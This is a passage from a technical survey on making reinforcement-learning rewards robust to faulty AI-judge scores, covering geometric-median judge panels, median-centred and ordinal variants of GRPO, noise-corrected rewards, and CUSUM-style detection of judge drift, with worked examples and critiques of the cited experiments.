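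Suppose the correct scores for two attributes are (2.5, 2.5) on a scale from 0 to 5. Three judges give (2, 2), (3, 2) and (3, 3), and a faulty fourth judge gives (0, 5). The mean is (2, 3). The fourth judge's scores are 2.83 away from the mean, while the others' are 1, 1.41 and 1 away, so the fourth judge gets the smallest weight. The next two estimates are (2.33, 2.67) and (2.44, 2.56), and the iteration converges to (2.5, 2.5).

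The faulty judge still has some influence on the final result, but the method bounds that influence because each judge pulls on the geometric median with the same force, however far away its scores are. If the fourth judge had given (−95, 100), in the same direction but much farther away, the result would still be (2.5, 2.5).

A simpler method, which takes the median of each attribute separately, also gives 2.5 and 2.5 in the example above, because a median can limit the effect of a bad score even when that score looks normal. Acharya and colleagues nevertheless use the same faulty scores, (0, 5), to argue against this method. They point out that 0 and 5 are each legitimate scores, so the error is visible only when the two are considered together. The pair is 3.54 points from the correct answer, and the geometric median takes this joint distance into account. Their argument is stronger when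 several judges fail in different directions, and in that case the experiments do show a difference between the methods.

### The error bound

The proof that RoPoLL's error is limited begins with a geometric fact. If at least a fraction 1 − a of the judges are within a distance r of the correct scores, the geometric median is within

r(1 − a)/√(1 − 2a)

of them, wherever the remaining judges are. The multiplier of r is 1.06 when a quarter of the judges are far off and 1.34 when 40% are. It grows without limit as a approaches one half.

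The second part estimates how many judges are close. Let α be the average contamination rate, σ the scatter of the judges' normal scores, and β a margin for bad luck, chosen so that α + β is below one half. If the judges err independently, then with probability at least 1 − exp(−Nβ²/2) the error of the geometric median is at most

(1 − α − β)/√(1 − 2α − 2β) × σ(C₁√d + √(log(2(1 − α)/β)/c))

where C₁ and c are constants. In words, the error depends on how much normal judges scatter, how many attributes they score and how often judges fail, but not on how extreme the failures are.

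The bound is more informative for large panels than for the smaller ones used in practice. With the constants from the proof (C₁ of about 3.6 and c = 1/8), five attributes, α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the error is at most 13.5σ, but guaranteeing this with 95% probability takes a panel of about 150 judges. With three judges, the guaranteed probability is never above 31%, because β must be below one half.

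Adding judges does not shrink the bound itself. In simulations in which 30% of the scores were bad, the geometric median's error levelled off at about 0.29 however many judges joined the panel. Acharya and colleagues also prove that no method can do better than a constant times

σ(√(d/N) + α/(1 − α))

whose second term is likewise independent of N. They describe the two bounds as matching on the first term, but the upper bound contains no such term, as they acknowledge in a remark in the appendix of their workshop version.

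### Experiments with injected errors

Acharya and colleagues tested RoPoLL on scores from the 13 open-weight judges whose parsing failures they had counted, using the same three benchmarks. People had rated the HelpSteer 2 responses on five attributes, and GPT-4 had rated 1,000 UltraFeedback responses on four. HelpSteer 3 has a single preference score per item.

They formed four panels of three judges each, with 21 to 89 billion parameters in total. They then replaced a random 10 to 50% of the judges' score lists with four kinds of errors and measured the root mean squared error (RMSE) against the benchmark's labels.

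| Injected error | What replaces a judge's scores | Geometric median compared with averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 for every attribute, as after a parsing failure | Within 0.3 points on the 89-billion panel |
| Inverted | The correct scores mirrored, so that a 3 on a scale from 0 to 4 becomes a 1 | Within 0.3 points on the 89-billion panel |
| Bimodal | The lowest or highest score at random for each attribute | Better at every rate from 10% |
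| Far-off | Numbers centred 10 points above the correct scores, with a very wide spread | Better by a factor of ten to several hundred |

The geometric median's advantage over averaging was clearest with bimodal errors at a rate of 30%. On HelpSteer 2, a panel with 38 billion parameters had an RMSE of 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with averaging, a reduction of 19% for the same number of calls. Taking the median of each attribute separately did worse than the geometric median on bimodal errors and about as well on the others.

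Acharya and colleagues also compare this panel with Mistral-Large-3, a single judge 18 times its size, which had an RMSE of 1.55. The comparison overstates the panel's advantage, because 30% of the single judge's scores were random extremes with no other judge to offset them. Averaging the panel's scores gave an RMSE 0.10 lower than the single judge's, and using the geometric median instead lowered it by another 0.27.

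On data without injected errors, averaging had a lower RMSE than the geometric median in every comparison. The geometric median's RMSE was 0.01% to 6.4% higher, with a median increase of 0.9%, which Acharya and colleagues call an insurance premium. These are the only results on the judges' own errors. Parsing failures did not affect any of the results, because the researchers removed them from the clean data and replaced them with injected errors everywhere else. They say the most important next step is a large test on natural failures in a real training task.

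A control experiment replaced some scores with the correct label plus bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 0.8. All the methods became more accurate as the share of replaced scores rose, because the injected scores were closer to the labels than the real scores they replaced. Averaging was slightly better than the geometric median, as theory predicts for unbiased noise. The control shows that RoPoLL has no advantage against this kind of noise, but it doesn't establish which kind of error real judges make.

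### Scores outside the scale

The ratio of averaging's RMSE to the geometric median's is largest for the far-off errors. At an error rate of 40% on HelpSteer 2, averaging had an RMSE of about 4,951 and the geometric median had one of about 9.2, a ratio of roughly 540. Each of the five attributes is scored from 0 to 4, so any guess within the scale would be off by at most about 8.9 points, which is less than even the geometric median's RMSE.

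A parser that checks the range would catch nearly all of these numbers, along with those behind the "unbounded" bias of the mean. According to a remark in the workshop version, the parser keeps every score on the scale. Among the roughly 28,000 real scorings collected, the most extreme reported departure from the scale is a −1 on HelpSteer 2, and nothing resembles the injected values. Without far-off errors, the case for RoPoLL rests mainly on the 19% gain with bimodal errors and on how well it handles parsing failures.

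### Two failures out of three

With three judges, the geometric median tolerates one bad judge. If two judges' outputs fail to parse and are both recorded as zeros, the geometric median is zero whatever score the third judge gives, while the mean is still a third of the correct score.

This makes the comparison depend on how often judges fail. Suppose each of three judges fails independently with probability r and otherwise gives exactly the correct score y. The expected squared error is

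- y²(r + 2r²)/3 for the mean
- y²(3r² − 2r³) for the geometric median.

The geometric median is more accurate than the mean when r is below 1/6, equally accurate at 1/6, and less accurate above it. The table shows the RMSE for a correct score of 3. The first two rows use the average failure rates that Acharya and colleagues measured on HelpSteer 2 and HelpSteer 3.

| Failure rate | Mean | Geometric median |
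|---|---|---|
| 0.59% | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 3.38% | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 1.20 | 1.39 |
| 50% | 1.73 | 2.12 |

This would explain why neither method won clearly on injected zeros, since the experiments went up to failure rates at which half of all panels contain two or more failures. RoPoLL's relative advantage is largest at the low failure rates that judges have in practice. At those rates, though, asking a judge again after a parsing failure takes few extra calls and removes most of the problem before the scores are combined.

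The assumption that the judges are independent is optimistic, because RoPoLL's judges share a rubric and a parser, and a fault in either can affect the whole panel at once. The broken prompt described earlier, in which a placeholder had replaced the rubric, would have made every judge on such a panel fail.

More judges help against independent failures, but only when the panel reaches the next odd size. Two failures can corrupt the result of a panel of three or four, but not that of a panel of five. If each judge fails on 3.38% of responses, a majority of a three-judge panel fails on about one response in 300, and a majority of a five-judge panel on about one in 2,700. Acharya and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off after three judges, but they tested panels of at most four, so they could not have seen the improvement from a fifth.

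### Effective panel size

Averaging is less effective when judges make the same mistakes. If every judge's error has the same variance and any two errors have the correlation γ, the average of N judges is only as precise as the average of

N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)γ)

independent judges. This effective panel size can never exceed 1/γ. In terms of the sum at the start of this section, γ is the share of a judge's error variance that comes from b, which no number of extra judges removes.

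Acharya and colleagues measured average correlations between judges of 0.49 on both HelpSteer benchmarks and 0.71 on UltraFeedback. Putting these into the formula gives:

| Judges | Effective size if γ = 0.49 | Effective size if γ = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.52 | 1.24 |
| 5 | 1.69 | 1.30 |
| 13 | 1.89 | 1.37 |
| Unlimited | 2.04 | 1.41 |

On these figures, a third judge adds little and a thirteenth almost nothing, which is why the paper uses panels of three. But the formula requires the correlation between the judges' errors, and 0.49 and 0.71 are correlations between their scores. Two good judges' scores correlate because both give high scores to good responses. If each judge's score is the correct score plus an independent error, and the errors have the same variance as the correct scores, the judges' scores correlate at 0.5 and their errors at 0. So a panel of three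 whose scores correlate at 0.49 could be worth three independent judges.

A second measurement is closer to the quantity in the formula. For each response, Acharya and colleagues recorded whether each judge's score fell within a set distance of the label, then calculated how strongly these hits and misses correlated between judges. The correlation was between 0.45 and 0.53 on HelpSteer 2 and UltraFeedback, which gives a panel of three an effective size of 1.45 to 1.58 judges. Some of this correlation may come from wrong labels, which make every judge that gives the correct score look wrong. The true effective size could therefore be somewhat larger.

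Correlation also weakens the error bound. For correlated judges, the guaranteed probability becomes 1 − 1/(β²N_eff). Because β is below one half, this is positive only if the effective size is above 4, and the measured correlations cap it at about 2. The theorem guarantees nothing for a panel of these judges, however large. The authors concede that the guarantee fails for their panels of three, but suggest that it would hold with β = 0.2 for 10 to 30 judges with a correlation of 0.2. That would require an effective size above 25, but a correlation of 0.2 limits it to 5.

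Choosing the judges whose scores correlate least may fill a panel with the noisiest candidates. On HelpSteer 2, the correlation between pairs ranged from 0.24 for Gemma-4B and Nemotron-9B to 0.71 for Ministral-14B and Magistral-Small, two models from the same developer. But Gemma-4B had fairly low correlations with nearly every other judge, a pattern that random error alone can produce. Comparing the judges' errors directly is a better way to choose, but it requires responses with trusted human labels.

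## Robust statistics inside the policy update

Panels and repeated scoring need extra calls to a judge. Another option avoids these calls by keeping one score per rollout and changing the calculation that turns a group's scores into advantages.

### One gross error in a group of five

Suppose five rollouts deserve scores from 5 to 9 on a scale from 1 to 10, but the judge's output for the best one fails to parse, and the code records a 1.

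| Rollout | Correct score | Correct advantage | Recorded score | Resulting advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −1.41 | 5 | −0.17 |
| B | 6 | −0.71 | 6 | +0.25 |
| C | 7 | 0 | 7 | +0.66 |
| D | 8 | +0.71 | 8 | +1.08 |
| E | 9 | +1.41 | 1 | −1.82 |

The mean falls from 7 to 5.4 and the standard deviation rises from 1.41 to 2.42. Training now discourages E, the best response. It also encourages B, although B's score is correct and below the true average. *MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) calls this an advantage sign flip.

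E's advantage is wrong because its score is wrong, and that error also distorts the other four advantages by moving the baseline, the value that GRPO subtracts from every score. A method can repair the baseline or change how the scores count, and the choice affects what the policy learns.

### Why a robust baseline preserves the goal

In its simplest form, reinforcement learning moves the policy π along the average, over responses y, of

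(r − b) ∇log π(y)

where r is the score, b is the baseline and ∇log π(y) is the direction that makes y more likely. The baseline contributes b times Σ π(y)∇log π(y) to this average. That sum is the gradient of Σ π(y), which is always 1, so it is zero. Any baseline that does not depend on the response itself therefore cancels out on average, and the policy still learns to maximise its expected score. A bad baseline only makes individual updates noisier.

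Unlike subtracting a baseline, changing the scores can change which answers the policy learns to prefer. If the code replaces each score r with g(r), the policy learns to maximise the average of g(r). Suppose a policy can answer in two ways. A cautious answer always scores 6, while a bold one scores 10 three times out of ten and 5 otherwise, for an average of 6.5. The bold answer stays half a point ahead whatever baseline the code subtracts. If the code caps all scores at 8, the bold answer's average drops to 5.9 and training favours the cautious one. That is the right result if the 10s are errors, but not if the bold answers deserved them.

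A robust baseline prevents this mistake but does not correct wrong scores. If the 10s are errors, the policy learns to produce the answers that receive them.

In GRPO, each rollout helps set its own baseline, so the cancellation is not exact. This is harmless when the baseline is the mean, because the average update shrinks but keeps its direction. In a group of G rollouts, a score minus the group mean equals (1 − 1/G) times the difference between that score and the mean of the others. The average update therefore shrinks by half with two rollouts and by an eighth with eight.

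The median introduces a small bias. In a group with an odd number of rollouts, a score that lies between the two middle scores of the others is itself the median, so its advantage is zero wherever in that gap it falls. Differences between typical scores therefore count less than differences between extreme ones. For continuous scores, a small difference in the middle of the distribution counts half as much as one at the far ends in groups of three, and 73% as much in groups of nine.

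GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives more weight to prompts whose scores vary little. This divisor, too, depends on the rollouts being scored. Patel and colleagues prove that, for groups of two rollouts with three possible scores, GRPO's average update is not the gradient of any fixed goal. In that case, GRPO has no fixed goal for a robust baseline to preserve. The discrepancy between the update and a true gradient shrinks as groups grow.

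### MC-GRPO

MC-GRPO, short for median-centred GRPO, replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the MAD:

A_i = (r_i − median) / (MAD + δ)

where δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. To train on G rollouts, the method samples G + 1, with G even, so that there is a single middle score. The middle rollout has an advantage of zero, and the code leaves it out of the update.

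In the example, the recorded scores have a median of 6 and a MAD of 1, so the advantages are −1, 0, +1, +2 and −5. B no longer gets a push in the wrong direction, but E gets a stronger one. E's share of the group's total push, ignoring signs, rises from 46% under GRPO to 56%. Unlike dividing by the standard deviation, dividing by the MAD does not limit how large an outlier's advantage can get.

When scores are pass-or-fail and a group has an odd number of rollouts, more than half of them have the same score, so the MAD is always zero. The formula then divides by δ alone, which gives any rollout in the minority, including a lone success, a very large advantage.

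In Kim's experiments, a program, not an AI judge, scored the answers. On GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, it gave 2 points for an answer that matched the reference exactly, 1.5 for the same number in another form and 0 for anything else. On Math-500, a harder set, it checked whether the answer was mathematically equivalent to the reference. The table shows the final accuracy in per cent.

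| Policy | Test | GRPO, 2 rollouts | MC-GRPO, 2 rollouts | GRPO, 8 rollouts | MC-GRPO, 8 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | GSM8K | 78.90 | 83.54 | 84.53 | 84.60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 76.57 | 77.93 | 79.00 | 79.02 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Math-500 | 65.01 | 68.62 | 70.00 | 70.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | Math-500 | 78.80 | 81.92 | 80.21 | 82.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Math-500 | 72.2 | 76.8 | 75.8 | 77.0 |

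With two rollouts, the first policy nearly reached the accuracy of GRPO with eight, in about a third of the training time. The extra rollout does not explain the gain. When Kim sampled three rollouts, subtracted their mean and dropped the one with the smallest advantage, accuracy was 79.68%. Plain GRPO with four rollouts reached 81.34%. (Kim lists the 83.54% run with three sampled rollouts in one place and four in another.)

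Using the median as the baseline seems sufficient on its own to improve accuracy. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, does not divide by any measure of spread, so Kim changed only its baseline. Accuracy on GSM8K with two rollouts rose from 79.15% to 85.36%.

To count sign flips, Kim drew 128 rollouts for each of 250 prompts and treated the signs of the advantages in this large group as correct. Smaller groups drawn from the 128 often produced different signs, though less often with a median baseline. These flips occurred because a small group happened to contain an unusually good or bad response, not because a score was wrong. The experiments therefore show that the method resists sampling noise, but they don't show whether it resists a judge's errors.

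Kim also reversed the signs of randomly chosen advantages during training, and reversing 5% of them lowered accuracy by about 4%. Flips that occur naturally probably do less harm because they mostly affect rollouts with scores close to the baseline, where advantages are small. The artificial flips also affected large advantages.

One test adds a point for correct formatting, which makes its rewards slightly more like a judge's graded scores, but Kim labels the results as placeholders. Kim also lists the reliance on rule-based rewards as a limitation, since scores from reward models or human preferences may have different noise and biases.

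### The Adaptive Robust Estimator

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace the mean with a more elaborate estimate. They train pairs of language models that answer a problem, criticise each other's answers and then rewrite their own. Each model earns a reward for its rewritten answer and for the improvement its criticism brought about in the other's. The Adaptive Robust Estimator, or ARE, then finds the centre of a batch of rewards:

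1. It splits the rewards into blocks.
2. In each block, it finds the value x that minimises Σ ρ(r_i − x), where ρ(u) = (|α − 2|/α) × [((u/c)²/|α − 2| + 1)^(α/2) − 1].
3. It takes the median of the block values as the baseline.

The function ρ sets the penalty for distance from the centre. As α approaches 2, ρ becomes the squared distance and x becomes the mean. As α falls, distant rewards have less influence on x. When α is below 1, their influence falls towards zero as distance grows, as it does in other redescending estimators. The parameter c sets the distance at which this weakening starts. ARE fits both α and c to the spread of rewards in the block, so the developer does not have to choose a cut-off.

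The blocks come from an older method, the median of means, which averages each block and takes the median of the averages. One extreme value can ruin a block's average, so one extreme value in each of half the blocks can ruin the result. Using a robust estimate within each block, as well as across them, reduces this weakness.

ARE changes only the baseline. The advantage is still

A_i = (r_i − centre) / σ

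with the ordinary standard deviation σ, which the outlier inflates. If ARE put the centre of the earlier example at 6.5, the middle of the four good scores, the advantages would be −0.62, −0.21, +0.21, +0.62 and −2.28. The four correctly scored rollouts are back on sensible sides of zero, but their advantages are small next to E's.

The main experiments used a reward model, a judge trained to output a number directly, but the errors were artificial. Li and colleagues added noise from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. On AMC23, a test of competition maths, a pair that included Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 32.5% with ARE and 22.5% with GRPO, a difference of four problems out of 40. The untrained model had scored 30%, so most of ARE's advantage came from avoiding the damage that noise did under GRPO.

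Other results were mixed. On MATH500, the same pair gained 0.6 points. For a pair that included Qwen2.5-7B, ARE scored 10 points higher than GRPO on AMC23, the same on MATH500 and 6.7 points lower on AIME24, a difference of two problems. On a fixed scale, a range check would catch the most extreme Cauchy noise, just as it would catch RoPoLL's far-off errors.

Simulations by Li and colleagues show what the robustness costs. The table gives the average error of each estimate on 200 values.

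| Data | Mean | ARE |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 0.057 | 0.093 |
| Bell curve with about 5% of values moved 100 units away, in either direction | 1.28 | 0.10 |
| Strongly skewed, with no bad values | 0.44 | 2.44 |

On the skewed data, ARE's error stayed at about 2.4 even with 5,000 values, because the densest part of a skewed distribution is not at its mean. This bias matters less in a baseline, since an inaccurate baseline adds noise without changing the goal. If a developer used ARE to combine several judges' scores into a reward, the same bias would become part of the goal.

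### ODRPO

ODRPO, the method of Patel and colleagues, changes how much each score counts. On a scale from 1 to 10, it replaces a score with ten yes-or-no answers. Did the rollout score at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to 10? It calculates an advantage for each threshold k and adds them up:

A_i = Σ w_k (r_i^(k) − μ_k) / σ_k

Here r_i^(k) is 1 if rollout i reached threshold k and 0 otherwise, μ_k is the share of the group that reached it, σ_k = √(μ_k(1 − μ_k)) is the standard deviation, and w_k is a weight. A threshold contributes nothing if all rollouts reach it or none do.

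Patel and colleagues argue that this confines a judge's noise to a few thresholds, but that holds only for small errors. If the judge gives an 8 instead of a 7, only threshold 8 changes, but when E's 9 becomes a 1, eight thresholds change. The table shows the resulting advantages, scaled so that each column has a standard deviation of 1.

| Rollout | Recorded score | GRPO | ODRPO, equal weights | ODRPO, Gini-Median weights |
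|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −0.17 | −0.09 | −0.67 |
| B | 6 | +0.25 | +0.26 | 0.00 |
| C | 7 | +0.66 | +0.62 | +0.73 |
| D | 8 | +1.08 | +1.06 | +1.39 |
| E | 1 | −1.82 | −1.85 | −1.45 |

With equal weights, ODRPO is no more robust than GRPO here. The last column uses the weights

w_k = √k × (0.1 + 4μ_k(1 − μ_k) × exp(−max(M − k, 0)/2))

where M is the group's median score. The factor 4μ_k(1 − μ_k), known as Gini impurity, is largest for thresholds that half of the rollouts reach. The exponential reduces the weight of thresholds below the median. Threshold 2, which only E misses, gets about a tenth of the weight of threshold 6. This protects the group from a false 1, but it also weakens the penalty for a deserved one. A deserved 1 matters here, because Patel and colleagues' judge had to give one for any violated requirement.

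The change of goal also shows in the mathematics. Let P_k be the probability that a rollout scores at least k. The expected score is 1 + P_2 + … + P_10, so a one-point rise in any of these probabilities is worth the same. Patel and colleagues show that ODRPO with equal weights and large groups instead maximises

(2/π) Σ arcsin(√P_k)

On this measure, a small increase in a probability of 1% counts five times as much as the same increase in a probability of 50%. The Gini factor more than cancels this, so the increase at 1% counts about two thirds as much as the one at 50%. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails for weights that depend on the group's median. It also fails when the code rescales advantages across a batch, as their code did in training.

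Unlike the tests of MC-GRPO, these experiments trained on the scores of a real judge with its own errors. It was the Qwen3-30B judge whose scatter Patel and colleagues had measured, and it scored each of eight rollouts per prompt once. They added ODRPO both to GRPO and to MaxRL, a related method that divides by the group's mean instead of its standard deviation. Three tests followed:

- FACTS, in which AI judges check whether answers stay faithful to a document
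- AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares answers with those of the untrained policy
- IFEval, in which a program checks whether the policy follows instructions.

The table gives scores in per cent, before and after adding ODRPO with Gini-Median weights.

| Policy | Method | FACTS | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 19.0 → 20.0 | 56.9 → 58.1 | 64.8 → 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MaxRL | 14.2 → 16.3 | 53.2 → 57.2 | 66.1 → 64.4 |
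| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 12.2 → 13.0 | 55.3 → 56.4 | 65.2 → 65.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | MaxRL | 11.7 → 13.3 | 55.3 → 56.0 | 64.3 → 66.4 |

Patel and colleagues report relative gains over MaxRL of up to 14.8% on FACTS (2.1 percentage points) and 7.5% on AlpacaEval (4.0 points), both with the larger policy. Even after the 14.8% gain, that policy scored lower on FACTS than plain GRPO did. ODRPO's average across the three tests was 1.2 to 2.5% higher than GRPO's, in relative terms. The method adds no measurable training time.

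Resistance to outliers may not be the main reason for these gains. ODRPO with equal weights raised the larger policy's average from GRPO's 46.9% to 47.8%, three quarters of the gain with Gini-Median weights, even though the equal-weights version does nothing about a distant outlier in the example above. That version may help by limiting the effect of small errors or by emphasising rare scores. Chance may also have played a part, since GRPO's reward crashed partway through training and ODRPO's did not.

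### Correcting for known error rates

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, keep every score and correct for the errors on average. Their method requires pass-or-fail rewards. Let ρ₊ be the rate at which the judge passes incorrect responses and ρ₋ the rate at which it fails correct ones. The corrected reward is

r̂ = (r − ρ₊) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

To estimate the two rates, they take a fifth of the problems, introduce mistakes into half of the correct answers and count the judge's errors. For AceMath-7B, a reward model for mathematics, ρ₊ was 0.020 and ρ₋ was 0.392. The corrected reward is then 1.67 for a pass and −0.03 for a fail. This removes the bias without identifying which scores are wrong, because a correct response passes 60.8% of the time and earns 1 on average, while an incorrect one passes 2% of the time and earns 0 on average.

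This correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO. Subtracting a constant from every reward and dividing by another changes the group's mean and standard deviation to match, so the advantages stay the same. In experiments with artificial errors, Qwen3-0.6B scored about the same on GSM8K with the correction (75.44%) as without it (75.73%). El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replaced GRPO's divisor with an estimate of how much the correct rewards vary. This raised accuracy to 77.88%, close to the 78.38% reached with correct rewards.

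Most of their experiments use Dr. GRPO, which has no divisor. The table shows results on GSM8K with real reward models, whose scores they converted to pass or fail.

| Policy | Reward model | ρ₊ | ρ₋ | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B | 0.020 | 0.392 | 52.52% | 59.21% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.216 | 0.324 | 63.98% | 68.50% |
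| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B | 0.020 | 0.392 | 70.90% | 73.20% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.216 | 0.324 | 72.61% | 74.88% |

Gains were smaller on programming tasks, where the reward model passed 53% of incorrect programs. Qwen3-0.6B improved from 9.01% to 10.50%, and Llama-3.2-1B from 8.55% to 8.68%.

In Dr. GRPO, the correction only divides every advantage by 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋, because subtracting the group mean cancels ρ₊. El Mansouri and colleagues used one pair of rates for all prompts, so with AceMath-7B they multiplied every advantage by 1.70. This increases the weight of the reward relative to the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting from its original behaviour. A developer could get much the same effect by weakening the penalty.

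The correction may do more than undo errors. With artificial error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the corrected Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.04%, while the same policy trained on correct rewards reached 65.69%. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation. The larger weight it puts on the reward could also explain the gain, and a run on correct rewards with the same multiplier could test this.

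### Do random errors slow learning or change its outcome?

El Mansouri and colleagues prove that uncorrected random errors lead GRPO to a worse final policy. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, conclude that such errors mainly slow it down. They summarise the judge's accuracy as J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes correct and incorrect responses equally often. If p is the probability of an incorrect response, then under GRPO

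dp/dt = −η (J/s) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and s is the standard deviation of the recorded rewards. When J is positive, p falls towards zero however small J is. When J is negative, p rises towards 1. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python code with artificial errors in the rewards, and accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J. No judge was involved.

The two conclusions differ because this equation leaves out the KL penalty. With the penalty, training stops where the penalty balances the reward, and errors weaken the reward. For Dr. GRPO, the final odds of a correct response are the original odds multiplied by e^(J/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues set β to 0.01, so even with a judge whose J is 0.1, training would eventually multiply the odds by about 22,000. But after ten epochs of training with such errors, Qwen3-0.6B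 reached only 48.38%, compared with 74.33% with correct rewards. Slow learning is a more plausible reason for that gap than a worse end point.

Both analyses assume that a judge has one error rate for all correct responses and another for all incorrect ones. The reward models above probably violate this assumption. AceMath-7B has a higher J than Llama3.1-8B-ORM (0.59 versus 0.46), but both policies ended up less accurate with AceMath-7B. El Mansouri and colleagues also measured the error rates on answers with planted mistakes, and the rates may differ on the policy's own responses.

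Suppose a judge passes 70% of long incorrect answers but only 60% of short correct ones. For this comparison J is −0.1, so training favours the long incorrect answers, but J over all responses can still be positive. If it is, dividing every advantage by this overall J makes training favour the incorrect answers more strongly.

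## Detecting when a stream of scores changes, and what changed

The methods described so far compare scores that a judge gives at about the same time. If the company behind a judge releases a new version overnight and every score falls by two points, no score in a group stands out, so a filter rejects nothing. Detecting the change requires comparing the new scores with earlier ones.

Changing a judge's prompt can change its scores drastically. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a judge scored the same eight saved outputs with three versions of its prompt, and the average scores were 0, 8 and 10 out of 10. The paper recommends keeping the judge and its prompt at fixed versions, and never pooling scores from different versions. Developers who run an open-weight judge on their own machines can keep it fixed, but a company that sells access to a judge may change it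 without notice.

### Change-points, false alarms and delay

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) applies the standard formulation of change-point detection to language models. Each interaction yields a number, such as a judge's score. The numbers follow one distribution before an unknown time κ, called the change-point, and another after it. A detector calculates a statistic from the numbers so far and raises an alarm the first time the statistic exceeds a threshold.

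An alarm before the change point κ is a false alarm. The detection delay is the number of observations from κ to the alarm. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the delay. Statisticians often express the false-alarm rate as an average run length, the average number of observations before an unchanged stream triggers an alarm.

### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, dates from 1954 and adds up deviations that are too small to notice one at a time:

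S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ₀ − k)

Here x_t is the latest observation, μ₀ is the normal mean and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum starts at zero, and the alarm sounds when it exceeds a threshold h.

Suppose a judge's scores normally have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. The developer sets k to 0.5 and h to 5. After the fifth score, a more generous version replaces the judge.

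| Observation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 6.3 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 7.9 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 8.1 | 7.3 |
| Score − 6.5 | −0.2 | −1.3 | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 5.5 |

The alarm sounds at observation 12, the seventh score from the new version. None of the scores is more than 2.1 standard deviations from the normal mean, so the classical three-standard-deviation rule would not have detected the change. The sum was last zero at observation 5, which gives an estimate of when the change happened.

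In an unchanged stream, each observation lowers the sum by k on average, and the maximum stops it from falling below zero. Without that floor, a long period without a change would build up a large negative sum that a later change would first have to cancel. *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (2023) describes the same idea as starting a new test for a change at every observation and raising the alarm as soon as any test detects one. The best k is half the size of the shift the developer wants to detect. A second sum with the signs reversed detects falls in the scores.

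The statistical software maker JMP gives the average number of observations before an alarm for both a chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5 and the three-standard-deviation rule.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Three-standard-deviation rule | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects small shifts much faster than the simpler rule, but is slightly slower to detect very large ones. An average of 465 observations between false alarms is low for a training run. If a developer adds one observation per training step, a 600-step run has a roughly 70% chance of at least one false alarm.

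When the shift is large, making false alarms rarer adds little to the detection delay. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) notes that no detector has the shortest delay for every change time, so in 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden looked for the shortest delay in the worst case. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), he proved that CUSUM comes close to it when false alarms are rare. For scores that follow a bell curve, CUSUM's delay then grows by about 2 ln(10)/δ² observations each time the average run length before a false alarm increases tenfold, where δ is the shift in standard deviations. That is about 5 observations for a shift of one standard deviation, but about 74 for a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation.

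### Page–Hinkley

CUSUM needs to know the normal mean in advance. The Page–Hinkley test replaces it with the running mean x̄_i of all observations up to that point:

m_t = Σ (x_i − x̄_i − k)

The alarm sounds when m_t exceeds its lowest value so far by more than a threshold.

The running mean also absorbs part of the change. In the example above, it rises from 6.06 at observation 5 to 6.78 at observation 12, and the Page–Hinkley statistic reaches only 1.7, compared with 5.5 for CUSUM. The test works better after a long stable period, when the running mean moves slowly.

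### Repeated tests and betting

A developer might instead run an ordinary significance test after every new score, to check whether the recent average differs from normal. At the 5% level, one test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of at least one. Successive tests share most of their data, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows more slowly, but it keeps growing as long as the stream runs.

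A betting e-process is a test that allows constant checking. It starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each new observation that the mean has changed. For observations g between 0 and 1 with a normal mean of q, a bet on a rise multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(g − q)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before g arrives. If the mean is still q, the game is fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, however long the game goes on. This holds for any shape of distribution.

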